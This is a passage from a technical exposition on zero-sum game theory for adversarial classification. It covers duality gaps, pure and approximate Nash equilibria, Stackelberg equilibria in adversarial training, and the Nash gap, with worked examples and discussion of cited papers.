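A zero gap does not guarantee that either player can attain the value. Suppose that the attacker picks $b$ in $[0,1]$ and that, whatever the defender does, the loss is $b$ if $b<1$ and 0 if $b=1$. The value is 1, and the attacker can get arbitrarily close to it, but no pure or mixed strategy attains it. A zero gap does guarantee that near-optimal strategies exist. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a 1977 result by S. H. Tijs that a two-player zero-sum game has a value if and only if it has a δ-approximate equilibrium for every $\delta>0$.

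Optimal strategies need not be unique either. In the modified Sion–Wolfe game with $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1, the defender attains the value of 1/3 by playing 1 with probability 2/3 and any fixed number slightly below $\alpha$ with probability 1/3. Infinitely many mixtures therefore give the same guarantee, though their payoffs may differ against an attacker who plays badly.

The value can be high even when the gap is zero. Suppose that half the data have class 0 and are at position 0, the other half have class 1 and are at position 1, and the perturbation budget is 0.6. The attacker can move every point to 0.5. Any decision region then misclassifies exactly half of the data, so the lower value is at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers 0 also misclassifies exactly half, however the attacker moves the points, so the upper value is at most 1/2. The gap is therefore zero and the defender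 has an optimal pure strategy, but its error rate is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

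## Pure Nash equilibria as saddle points

The value of a game tells each player what that player can guarantee alone. Stability is a property of a pair of strategies. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a pair of pure strategies $(a^*,b^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$\sup_{b\in\mathcal B}L(a^*,b)\;\le\;L(a^*,b^*)\;\le\;\inf_{a\in\mathcal A}L(a,b^*).$$

The left inequality means that no attack does more damage to $a^*$ than $b^*$ does, so $b^*$ is a best response to $a^*$. The right inequality means that no defender strategy does better against $b^*$ than $a^*$ does, so $a^*$ is a best response to $b^*$. An equilibrium is therefore a pair of mutual best responses. Both inequalities are equalities because the supremum is taken over all attacks, including $b^*$, and the infimum over all defender strategies, including $a^*$.

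Mathematicians also call such a pair a *saddle point* of the payoff, because the middle of a saddle is the lowest point in one direction and the highest in the other. In a table whose rows are the defender's strategies, a saddle point is an entry that is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column. In the previous section's table with losses 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the saddle point is the 0.3 at $(a_1,b_1)$. The guarding game has no saddle point, because in every cell one player would rather switch.

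Chess, draughts and tic-tac-toe all have pure equilibria if a pure strategy is defined as a complete plan that specifies a move for every position. In tic-tac-toe, the equilibrium outcome is a draw.

### The equivalence theorem

A pair $(a^*,b^*)$ is a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if all of the following hold:

- The duality gap of the game is zero.
- The defender's strategy attains the upper value: $\sup_b L(a^*,b)=\overline V$.
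- The attacker's strategy attains the lower value: $\inf_a L(a,b^*)=\underline V$.

Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, proves this for an arbitrary real-valued payoff. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives a similar proof and points out that it needs neither convexity nor compactness.

Suppose first that $(a^*,b^*)$ is an equilibrium. Then

$$\overline V\;\le\;\sup_b L(a^*,b)\;\le\;L(a^*,b^*)\;\le\;\inf_a L(a,b^*)\;\le\;\underline V.$$

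The two inner inequalities are the definition of equilibrium. The two outer ones hold because $\overline V$ is an infimum over all defender strategies and $\underline V$ is a supremum over all attacks. Since $\underline V\le\overline V$ by the max-min inequality, all five quantities are equal, and the three conditions follow.

For the converse, any pair at all satisfies

$$\inf_a L(a,b^*)\;\le\;L(a^*,b^*)\;\le\;\sup_b L(a^*,b).$$

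If both strategies attain their values, the left end is $\underline V$ and the right end is $\overline V$. If the gap is also zero, the two ends are equal, so $L(a^*,b^*)$ equals both and $(a^*,b^*)$ is an equilibrium.

Pydi and Jog define a pure Nash equilibrium of the classification game by the three conditions. By the theorem, this is equivalent to defining it by mutual best responses.

The theorem also gives a way to find every equilibrium, which *Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* (2025) describes. The method finds the set $\mathcal A^*$ of defender strategies that minimise the worst-case loss and the set $\mathcal B^*$ of attacks that maximise the guaranteed loss. If the minimum worst-case loss equals the maximum guaranteed loss, the equilibria are exactly the pairs in $\mathcal A^*\times\mathcal B^*$; otherwise there are none.

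In a finite game both players always have optimal pure strategies, so a pure equilibrium exists exactly when the pure gap is zero. In an infinite game, too, a nonzero gap can be the only thing that prevents a pure equilibrium. In an example from Calder, the defender chooses $a$ from $[-1,1]$, the attacker chooses $b$ from $\{-1,1\}$, and the loss is $ab$. The defender's optimal strategy is $a=0$, which limits the loss to 0. Either attack is optimal for an attacker who commits first, but it guarantees only that the loss is at least −1. Both players have optimal strategies, but the gap is 1, so there is no pure equilibrium. If the attacker may choose any number in $[-1,1]$, the gap is zero and $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium.

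### When there are several equilibria

All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, because the payoff of each one equals the value. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) proves this by comparing deviations between two equilibria. If $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ are both equilibria, then

$$L(a_1,b_1)\le L(a_2,b_1)\le L(a_2,b_2)\le L(a_1,b_2)\le L(a_1,b_1).$$

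At each step, one player switches away from an equilibrium strategy or back to one, and the definition of equilibrium gives the direction of the inequality. The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal.

If $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ are equilibria, then so are $(a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_2,b_1)$. This follows from the theorem, since $a_1$ and $a_2$ both attain the upper value, $b_1$ and $b_2$ both attain the lower value, and the gap is zero. The players therefore do not have to agree on an equilibrium in advance. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that a single strategy can be called a Nash strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, whereas in general only a collection with one strategy per player counts as an equilibrium.

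*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adds that, for finite games in mixed strategies, the set of equilibria is convex because it is the solution set of a linear program. Solving this program gives an equilibrium in polynomial time.

Neither property holds in general when the payoffs don't sum to zero. Suppose two friends want to meet and both prefer the café to the park. Each cell gives the first friend's payoff, then the second's.

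| | Second friend: café | Second friend: park |
|---|---|---|
| First friend: café | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First friend: park | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting at the café and meeting at the park are both equilibria, but their payoffs differ. If one friend goes to the café and the other goes to the park, they miss each other, and either would gain by switching.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies games in which a defender protects targets from an attacker. These games need not be zero-sum, because the two players may value the targets differently. The paper maps each equilibrium to an equilibrium of a related zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoffs are unchanged. So, as in a zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy of the defender minimises the most that the attacker can gain.

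### A zero gap without an equilibrium

As the previous section showed, a zero gap does not guarantee that either player has an optimal strategy, and an equilibrium requires both players to have one. Suppose the defender chooses a real number $w$, the attacker has only one strategy, and the loss is $e^{-w}$. The upper and lower values are both $\inf_w e^{-w}=0$, so the game has a value. But $e^{-w}$ is positive for every $w$, and the defender can always reduce it by increasing $w$, so there is no equilibrium.

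*Saddle points in completely regular topological spaces* (2023) gives another example, in which the would-be saddle point lies just outside the strategy sets. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a small change to the payoff can turn a nearly optimal pair into an exact saddle point. In the present example, replacing the loss $e^{-w}$ with the larger of $e^{-w}$ and 0.001 changes it by less than 0.001 and makes every $w$ above 6.91 optimal.

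Like $e^{-w}$, two common training losses can approach 0 without reaching it. Let a linear classifier give the input $x$ the score $s=w\cdot x$, and let $y$ be +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0. The exponential loss is $e^{-ys}$ and the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$. A finite data set is separable if some $w$ gives every point a score with the correct sign, so $ys>0$ for every point. Scaling this $w$ by $t$ multiplies every $ys$ by $t$, so both losses fall towards 0 as $t$ grows. Neither loss ever equals 0, so no $w$ is optimal.

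This remains true with an attacker if the data stay separable under every attack. For example, a class 1 point could be at $+1$ and a class 0 point at $-1$, with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon<1$. For any $w>0$, the attacker's best move is to shift each point by $\varepsilon$ towards 0, which gives a worst-case exponential loss of $e^{-w(1-\varepsilon)}$. Its infimum is 0, and the lower value is also 0 because losses are never negative. The gap is therefore zero, but there is no equilibrium.

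If $\varepsilon\ge1$, the attacker can move both points to 0, where every $w$ gives a score of 0 and a loss of 1. The defender can hold the loss to 1 by choosing $w=0$. These two strategies form an equilibrium, so in this example an equilibrium exists against a strong attacker but not a weak one.

For $\varepsilon<1$, no optimum exists because of the choice of loss. Every positive $w$ gives the same decision region, and $w=1$ already has an adversarial risk of 0 under the 0-1 loss. Restricting $w$ to an interval $[-E,E]$ also produces an equilibrium, at $w=E$, but its payoff depends on the arbitrary limit $E$.

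### Best responses that belong to no equilibrium

Every strategy in an equilibrium is a best response to the other player's strategy, but a best response to an equilibrium strategy need not belong to any equilibrium. The last example of the previous section, with equally common classes 0 and 1 at positions 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.6, shows this. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers under three attacks. The "swap" attack moves the class 0 points to 0.6 and the class 1 points to 0.4.

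| | Leave the data alone | Move all points to 0.5 | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Answer 1 at 0.5 and above | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Answer 1 below 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the table's only equilibrium, the defender always answers 0 and the attacker moves all points to 0.5. All three classifiers have an error rate of 1/2 against that attack, so all are best responses. But the other two have a worst-case loss of 1, and "answer 1 below 0.5" gets every unaltered point wrong. A defender who finds the most damaging altered data and then picks any classifier that is optimal on it may therefore choose a very bad one.

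The attacker faces the same problem. If the defender always answers 0, all attacks do equally well, so leaving the data unchanged is a best response. The defender would then switch to answering 1 at 0.5 and above, and make no errors.

Suppose the duality gap is zero, both players have optimal strategies, and the optimal attack $b^*$ has exactly one best response. Then that best response is the defender's only optimal strategy. This follows from the equivalence theorem, because $b^*$ forms an equilibrium with any optimal defender strategy, which must therefore be a best response to $b^*$. *Compression for Distributed Optimization and Timely Updates* (2023) uses this argument to prove that a scheme is optimal.

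*Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* uses it to build a test that tells two sets of quantum states apart. The method finds the pair of states, one from each set, that is hardest to distinguish, and uses the best test for that pair. To make this test unique, the paper assumes that the weighted difference of the two states has full rank, meaning it has no zero eigenvalues. If several tests were equally good for that pair, the one chosen might do badly on other states in the sets.

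### What counts as pure

The way a game is described determines which strategies count as pure, and can determine whether a pure equilibrium exists. For example, suppose an attacker has a budget of 1 and the data lie on a line. Half of the data are at 0 and have class 0. The other half have class 1 and are split equally between −2 and +2. The defender may choose any decision region.

Suppose first that the attacker's pure strategies are whole distributions. One such strategy sends half of the class 0 points to −1 and half to +1, and moves the class 1 points inwards to −1 and +1. Both positions then hold equal amounts of each class, so every decision region misclassifies half of the data. A defender who always predicts class 0 misclassifies half of the data whatever the attacker does. These two strategies form a pure equilibrium with value 1/2, even though the attack splits the mass at 0.

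Suppose that the attacker's pure strategies are rules that assign one destination to each pair of input and label. All class 0 points must move together. If they move to +1, the defender can label −1 as class 1 and +1 as class 0, and misclassifies at most the quarter of the data that started at +2. Moving them to −1 is no better for the attacker, and if they move anywhere in between, they never meet the class 1 points. The lower value is therefore 1/4.

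The upper value is still 1/2. To protect the class 1 points at −2 from every attack, the defender must label everything from −3 to −1 as class 1, and the attacker can then send all the class 0 points to −1. The same holds on the right. A defender who protects neither group loses both quarters. The gap is 1/4, so this version of the game has no pure equilibrium. If the attacker flips a fair coin to choose between a leftward and a rightward rule, the gap closes, because the expected effect is exactly the split distribution that a pure attack produces in the first version.

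Pydi and Jog compare three kinds of attacker: one who uses rules, one who picks a random destination for each point, and one who picks whole distributions. For a fixed classifier, the adversarial risk can only stay the same or rise in that order. When the three risks are equal for every classifier, so are the upper values, since the upper value is the infimum of those risks. The lower values may still differ, as the example shows. Statements about equilibria therefore do not carry over automatically from one kind of attacker to another. (When no single point carries positive mass, a rule can approximate a split by sending neighbouring points in opposite directions.)

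Any mixed strategy becomes pure if we redefine the strategy set to consist of probability distributions, so the equivalence theorem covers mixed equilibria with the same proof. But allowing randomness does not always make a strategy set convex. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) considers games with several moves, in which a *behavioural* strategy randomises separately at each decision. If players can forget what they knew or did earlier, the sets of these strategies may not be convex and the minimax theorem does not apply. A strategy with the best guarantee then need not be part of any equilibrium.

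### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

A Nash equilibrium treats the two players alike. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* applies when one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the choice and replies. With the defender as leader, $(a^*,b^*)$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium if $a^*$ minimises the worst-case loss and $b^*$ is a best response to $a^*$:

$$L(a^*,b^*)=\sup_b L(a^*,b)=\overline V.$$

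This condition does not involve the lower value, so a Stackelberg equilibrium does not need a zero gap. In the guarding game, guarding the left and attacking the right is a Stackelberg equilibrium with a loss of 1. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the defender would want to switch after seeing the attack, but the Stackelberg game does not allow switching.

By the equivalence theorem, every pure Nash equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, whichever player leads. The converse can fail even when the gap is zero. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) states that a zero gap makes every Stackelberg equilibrium a saddle point, which is a version of the mistake about best responses. In its notation, the leader picks $\theta$ to maximise the payoff and the follower picks $\eta$ to minimise it. The proof has to show that the leader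 cannot gain by switching away from $\theta^*$, meaning that the best switch gives at most the current payoff. Instead, it shows twice that the best switch gives at least the current payoff.

The payoff $\theta\eta$, with $\theta$ and $\eta$ in $[-1,1]$, shows that a Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. The value is 0 and the leader's only optimal choice is $\theta=0$. Every $\eta$ is then a best response, including $\eta=1$, so $(0,1)$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium. But against $\eta=1$ the leader would gain by switching to $\theta=1$. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (2020) correctly notes that Stackelberg equilibria need not be Nash equilibria even for convex-concave losses. With a zero gap, the leader's strategy belongs to a Nash equilibrium if the follower also has an optimal strategy, but the follower's reply may not belong to one.

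Adversarial training, if solved exactly, finds the defender's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) proves that such an equilibrium exists for networks of fixed width and depth whose weights lie in an interval $[-E,E]$, if the loss is continuous. The proof takes a sequence of networks whose worst-case losses approach the infimum. Because the set of weights is compact, some subsequence converges, and continuity of the loss makes the limit optimal. The proof does not need the loss to be convex in the weights.

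They then compare three games on a finite training set, where an attack consists of one altered copy of each training input. In $\mathcal G_1$, which is adversarial training, the defender moves first. In $\mathcal G_2$ the attacker moves first and seeks the altered inputs that are hardest for all networks of the given structure. In $\mathcal G_3$ the players move simultaneously and may randomise. The equilibrium losses satisfy $\mathcal G_1\ge\mathcal G_3\ge\mathcal G_2$, because they are the upper value, the mixed value and the lower value of the same game.

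Gao and colleagues show that the inequalities can be strict with a game whose rows are $(0,-a)$ and $(-1,0)$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a=1/2$ the results are:

| Game | Who commits first | Equilibrium loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal G_1$ | Defender | 0 |
| $\mathcal G_3$ | Neither; both randomise | −1/3 |
| $\mathcal G_2$ | Attacker | −1/2 |

In $\mathcal G_3$ the defender plays the first row with probability 2/3 and the attacker plays the first column with probability 1/3. Randomising could save the defender 1/3, the difference between $\mathcal G_1$ and $\mathcal G_3$.

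For the networks themselves, both $\mathcal G_1$ and $\mathcal G_2$ have optimal solutions because the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. By the equivalence theorem, a pure Nash equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the two games have the same equilibrium loss. Gao and colleagues say in their introduction that Nash equilibria do not exist for networks with a fixed structure, which is too strong as a general statement. Their later wording, that pure equilibria do not necessarily exist, is more accurate.

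They also claim that the network from $\mathcal G_1$ has the highest possible adversarial accuracy if the loss is the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The proof assumes that a network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors, which is not always true. A network with worst-case margin losses of −10, −10 and 1 on three inputs has a lower average than one with −1, −1 and −1, but it misclassifies one input while the other network misclassifies none. Solving the Stackelberg game minimises the worst-case value of the chosen loss, and a different loss may favour a different network.

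## Approximate equilibria and what they guarantee

A game can have a value without having an equilibrium, and even when an equilibrium exists, a numerical method usually stops short of it. A weaker definition lets each player fall slightly short of a best response. For a tolerance $\delta\ge0$, a pair $(a^*,b^*)$ is a *δ-approximate equilibrium* if

$$\sup_{b\in\mathcal B}L(a^*,b)-\delta\;\le\;L(a^*,b^*)\;\le\;\inf_{a\in\mathcal A}L(a,b^*)+\delta.$$

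The left inequality means that no attack raises the loss against $a^*$ by more than $\delta$ compared with $b^*$. The right inequality means that no defender strategy lowers the loss against $b^*$ by more than $\delta$ compared with $a^*$. When $\delta=0$, the inequalities define a pure Nash equilibrium. Pydi and Jog state the definition in this form for the classification game, where $a^*$ is a decision region and $b^*$ is a pair of altered data distributions. The definition also covers mixed strategies if $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ are sets of probability distributions.

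### Four guarantees

Write $W(a)=\sup_b L(a,b)$ for the worst-case loss of a defender strategy, and $S(b)=\inf_a L(a,b)$ for the loss that an attack secures whatever the defender does. The upper value is the infimum of $W$ and the lower value is the supremum of $S$, so for any pair at all

$$S(b^*)\le\underline V\le\overline V\le W(a^*).$$

Now suppose that $(a^*,b^*)$ is a δ-approximate equilibrium.

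1. *The payoff is close to the value.* The left inequality of the definition gives $L(a^*,b^*)\ge W(a^*)-\delta\ge\overline V-\delta$. The right one gives $L(a^*,b^*)\le S(b^*)+\delta\le\underline V+\delta$. If the game has a value $V$, the payoff is therefore within $\delta$ of it.
2. *The duality gap of the game is at most $2\delta$.* Step 1 shows that $\overline V-\delta\le L(a^*,b^*)\le\underline V+\delta$, and rearranging the two ends gives $\overline V-\underline V\le2\delta$.
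3. *The defender's worst-case loss is at most the value plus $2\delta$.* The definition gives $W(a^*)\le L(a^*,b^*)+\delta$, and step 1 bounds the right-hand side by $\underline V+2\delta$.
4. *The attacker secures at least the value minus $2\delta$.* In the same way, $S(b^*)\ge L(a^*,b^*)-\delta\ge\overline V-2\delta$.

The factor of 2 in the last two guarantees comes from adding two shortfalls. The payoff may exceed the value by up to $\delta$ because $a^*$ may not be the defender's best reply to $b^*$, and a better attack on $a^*$ may add up to another $\delta$. A defender who knows the payoff at the pair can instead use the bound $W(a^*)\le L(a^*,b^*)+\delta$, which doesn't require knowing the value and is never worse.

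If the players' possible gains differ, with $\delta_B$ for the attacker and $\delta_A$ for the defender, then by the same steps the payoff lies between $V-\delta_B$ and $V+\delta_A$, and the worst-case loss is at most $V+\delta_A+\delta_B$. These bounds are useful only when both gains are small. If the attack is an exact best response, $\delta_B$ is zero, but the defender's strategy may still be poor.

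The second guarantee also limits how stable a pair can be. In the Sion–Wolfe game the mixed values differ by $2/21$, so no pair of mixed strategies is a δ-approximate equilibrium for any $\delta$ below half that gap, $1/21$ or about 0.048. In some games a pair attains the bound of half the gap. In the earlier game on $[0,1]$ with loss $(a-b)^2$, the pure gap is 1/4. At $a=1/2$ and $b\approx0.146$ the loss is 1/8. The attacker can raise it to 1/4 by switching to $b=1$, and the defender can lower it to 0 by changing $a$ to match $b$, so each can gain 1/8, which is half the gap.

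### From near-optimal strategies to an approximate equilibrium

The guarantees have a converse, for games with a finite value $V$. Call a defender strategy *α-optimal* if its worst-case loss is at most $V+\alpha$, and an attack *β-optimal* if it secures at least $V-\beta$. Any α-optimal $a^*$ and β-optimal $b^*$ together form an $(\alpha+\beta)$-approximate equilibrium. To prove this, subtract the two conditions to get

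$$W(a^*)-S(b^*)\le(V+\alpha)-(V-\beta)=\alpha+\beta.$$

The payoff $L(a^*,b^*)$ lies between $S(b^*)$ and $W(a^*)$. The attacker can gain at most $W(a^*)-L(a^*,b^*)$ by deviating, and the defender at most $L(a^*,b^*)-S(b^*)$, so neither can gain more than $\alpha+\beta$.

It follows that *a game has a finite value if and only if it has a δ-approximate equilibrium for every $\delta>0$*. This is the result of Tijs mentioned in the section on values. Suppose first that the value is finite, and let $\delta>0$. By the definitions of infimum and supremum, some defender strategy and some attack are each $\delta/2$-optimal, and together they form a δ-approximate equilibrium. Conversely, suppose that for every $\delta>0$ there is a δ-approximate equilibrium $(a^*,b^*)$. Its payoff is a real number, so $W(a^*)$ and $S(b^*)$ are finite, and so are the two values between them. The duality gap is at most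 $2\delta$ for every $\delta>0$, so it is zero.

Equal values guarantee an approximate equilibrium only if they are finite. For example, if the defender has a single strategy and the attacker chooses any positive integer as the loss, both values are $+\infty$. The attacker can always gain more than any given $\delta$ by choosing a larger number, so no approximate equilibrium exists.

Everett's *Recursive Games* (1955) studies games that move between positions, may never end, and pay out only when play stops. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Recursive game*, every finite two-player zero-sum game of this kind has a value, and for every positive tolerance both players have *stationary* strategies that are optimal to within that tolerance. A stationary strategy uses the same probabilities whenever play returns to the same position.

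A small example shows why exact optimality cannot always be achieved in such games. Each day an attacker strikes or waits, and a defender uses or saves a single-use shield. The loss is 1 if the attacker strikes while the defender saves the shield. It is also 1 if the defender uses the shield while the attacker waits, since the attacker can then strike freely. The loss is 0 if the defender uses the shield on the day the attacker strikes. If the attacker waits and the defender saves the shield, the game continues to the next day, and if this goes on forever the loss is 0.

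An attacker who strikes with probability $p$ every day secures at least $1-p$. The shield can block a strike only on the day the defender uses it, and the attacker strikes on that day with probability at most $p$. If the defender never uses it, a strike eventually succeeds. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, the value is 1. But no attacker strategy secures exactly 1. If the attacker never strikes, the payoff is 0 against a defender who also waits. Otherwise, there is a first day on which the attacker strikes with positive probability, and the defender can use the shield on that day. Striking with probability $\delta$ each day, together with any defender strategy, gives a δ-approximate equilibrium.

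### A game in which three of the bounds are exact

The game with loss $(a-b)^2$ showed that the second guarantee can fail if its multiple of $\delta$ is replaced by any smaller one. The following game shows the same for the first, third and fourth guarantees. Its entries are the defender's losses.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| $a_2$ | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

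The worst-case losses of the rows are 0.24 and 0.20, so the upper value is 0.20. The smallest losses under the three attacks are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.20, so the lower value is also 0.20. The exact equilibria are $(a_2,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_3)$. The next table gives the largest gain each player could make by deviating, for three other pairs and one of the equilibria.

| Pair | Payoff | Attacker's gain | Defender's gain | Smallest δ |
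|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a_1,b_1)$ | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $(a_2,b_2)$ | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $(a_1,b_2)$ | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| $(a_2,b_1)$ | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ are 0.02-approximate equilibria. Their payoffs are 0.02 above and 0.02 below the value, respectively, which is the largest difference the first guarantee allows. A defender who plays $a_1$ because the pair $(a_1,b_1)$ looks stable can lose as much as 0.24, which is the value plus $2\delta$. An attacker who plays $b_2$ is guaranteed only 0.16, which is the value minus $2\delta$.

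In a zero-sum game, combining one player's strategy from one exact equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another gives an exact equilibrium, but doing the same with $\delta$-approximate equilibria can increase the tolerance. If the defender takes $a_1$ from the first pair and the attacker takes $b_2$ from the second, the result is only a 0.08-approximate equilibrium. Each strategy from a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium is $2\delta$-optimal by the third or fourth guarantee, so by the converse any recombined pair is at worst a $4\delta$-approximate equilibrium, and here $4\delta=0.08$. Two players who use strategies from separately computed approximate equilibria should therefore allow for four times the tolerance.

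### The Nash gap of a pair

A single number often summarises how far a pair is from equilibrium. The *Nash gap* is the sum of the two players' largest gains:

$$N(a^*,b^*)=\big[W(a^*)-L(a^*,b^*)\big]+\big[L(a^*,b^*)-S(b^*)\big]=W(a^*)-S(b^*).$$

The payoff at the pair cancels when the two players' possible gains from deviating are added, so computing the Nash gap takes one best-response calculation for each player and does not require the value of the game. *Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (Do, Aldridge and Nguyen, 2026) uses the Nash gap for this reason. Its method adjusts the parameters of quantum circuits whose measurements generate the players' mixed strategies. The method may settle at parameters where small changes have no first-order effect on the payoff, even if the strategies are not an equilibrium, so the paper checks the strategies by their Nash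 gap in the original game.

The relation to $\delta$ takes two lines. The gains are non-negative, so their sum is at least the larger one and at most twice the larger one:

$$\max(\delta_A,\delta_B)\;\le\;N(a^*,b^*)\;\le\;2\max(\delta_A,\delta_B).$$

The smallest tolerance for which a pair is an approximate equilibrium is $\max(\delta_A,\delta_B)$. A pair with a Nash gap of at most $\delta$ is therefore a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium, and a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium has a Nash gap of at most $2\delta$. At the pair $(a_1,b_1)$ above, the two players' gains are equal, so the Nash gap of 0.04 is twice the smallest tolerance. At $(a_1,b_2)$ only the attacker can gain, so the Nash gap and the smallest tolerance are both 0.08.

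Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, and many other papers call this number the duality gap. Inserting the upper and lower values shows how it relates to the gap of the game:

$$N(a^*,b^*)=\underbrace{W(a^*)-\overline V}_{\text{defender's excess}}+\underbrace{\overline V-\underline V}_{\text{gap of the game}}+\underbrace{\underline V-S(b^*)}_{\text{attacker's shortfall}}.$$

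All three terms are non-negative when the values are finite, so the Nash gap of any strategy pair is at least the game's duality gap. Near-optimal strategies bring the Nash gap arbitrarily close to the duality gap, which is therefore the infimum of the Nash gap over all pairs. In a game without a value, the duality gap is positive, so no algorithm can reduce the Nash gap to zero.

The decomposition also shows that the defender's worst-case loss exceeds the upper value by at most $N$. For example, if a pair has a Nash gap of 0.04, the excess is at most 0.04. Treating the pair as a 0.04-approximate equilibrium and applying the third guarantee gives a valid but weaker bound of 0.08.

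*Half the Nash gap of a pure pair is the smallest change to the payoffs that makes the pair an exact equilibrium.* This interpretation helps when the payoffs themselves are uncertain. To see that no smaller change is enough, suppose $(a^*,b^*)$ is an exact equilibrium of a second game whose payoff differs from $L$ by at most $\eta$ at every pair. In that game, the worst-case loss of $a^*$ equals the loss that $b^*$ secures. Going back to $L$ changes each of these by at most $\eta$, so the Nash gap is at most $2\eta$.

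Conversely, if the Nash gap is at most $2\eta$, we can make $(a^*,b^*)$ a saddle point by changing each payoff by at most $\eta$. We lower every other payoff in the row of $a^*$ by $\eta$, so that each is at most $W(a^*)-\eta$, and raise every other payoff in the column of $b^*$ by $\eta$, so that each is at least $S(b^*)+\eta$. The pair is then a saddle point if we set its own payoff between these two bounds. This is possible because $W(a^*)-\eta\le S(b^*)+\eta$, and the new payoff can be within $\eta$ of the old one because the old one lies between $S(b^*)$ and $W(a^*)$. For $(a_1,b_1)$ in the table, it is enough to lower 0.24 to 0.22 and raise 0.20 in the first column to 0.22.

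If someone solves a game exactly but has every payoff wrong by up to 0.01, the solution is therefore a 0.02-approximate equilibrium of the true game. (Establishing such an error bound from experiments is a separate problem.)

### Sum or maximum

The definition of a δ-approximate equilibrium limits the larger of the two gains, while the Nash gap is their sum. This choice changes the guarantees by at most a factor of 2, but it matters more for algorithms. In a finite game with mixed strategies, $W$ is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of the defender's probabilities, and $S$ is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions of the other player's probabilities. The Nash gap $W-S$ is therefore convex in the two strategies together.

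The larger gain need not be convex, because the payoff no longer cancels. For example, suppose we average the pairs $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, so that the defender plays $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability 1/2 each and the attacker does the same with $b_1$ and $b_2$. The expected loss is 0.19. The defender cannot lower it, but the attacker can raise it to 0.22 by playing $b_3$. The average of two 0.02-approximate equilibria is therefore only a 0.03-approximate equilibrium. Its Nash gap is 0.03, below the 0.04 of each original pair, as convexity requires.

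Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm on this property in *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games*. Earlier methods for games that need not be zero-sum reduced the larger of the two players' gains, while this one reduces their sum, the Nash gap. At each step it solves a linear program, usually much smaller than the one for the whole game, to find the direction in which the gap falls fastest. A good direction exists because the gap is convex and falls to zero along the straight line from the current pair to an exact equilibrium, so its initial slope is at least as steep as the drop from its current level to zero. That level is above $\delta$ if the pair is not yet a δ-approximate equilibrium. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

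Some methods can fail even when the measure they try to reduce is convex. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) studies a version of fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly mixes some of the current best response into their strategy. A greedy version chooses the amount that reduces the Nash gap most. Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1. Each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the Nash gap is 2. The best first step has each player choose rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, which reduces the gap to 2/3.

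Paper and scissors are now equally good replies. If the players break the tie in favour of paper, any further step towards paper increases the gap, so the greedy rule gives a step of zero and the process stops. In their numerical run, a rounding error in the step size broke the tie in favour of scissors, and the next step, of size 1/2, reduced the gap to 1/3. Their proposed algorithm uses a small minimum step so that it doesn't depend on a rounding error. They prove that its Nash gap falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, with a constant that depends on the game.

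### One-sided and well-supported versions

Meunier and colleagues use a one-sided definition for the game in which the defender may randomise over classifiers. The attacker must be exactly optimal, so $S(b^*)=\underline V$, and only the defender may fall short, with $W(a^*)\le\underline V+\delta$. The Nash gap is therefore at most $\delta$, so the pair is also a δ-approximate equilibrium in the two-sided sense. The defender's worst-case loss exceeds the value by at most $\delta$, compared with $2\delta$ under the two-sided definition. Conversely, replacing the attack in a two-sided δ-approximate equilibrium with an exactly optimal one gives a one-sided equilibrium with tolerance $2\delta$, by the third guarantee.

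The one-sided definition requires an optimal attack to exist, but not an optimal strategy for the defender. In the setting of Meunier and colleagues, an optimal attack exists because the set of altered distributions within the budget is compact and the loss that an attack secures is upper semicontinuous, so it has a maximum on that set. The upper semicontinuity follows from their assumption that the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the data. This makes the expected loss upper semicontinuous in the altered distribution, and the loss that an attack secures is an infimum of such functions. The defender may have no optimal strategy, because Meunier and colleagues do not assume that the set of classifiers is compact.

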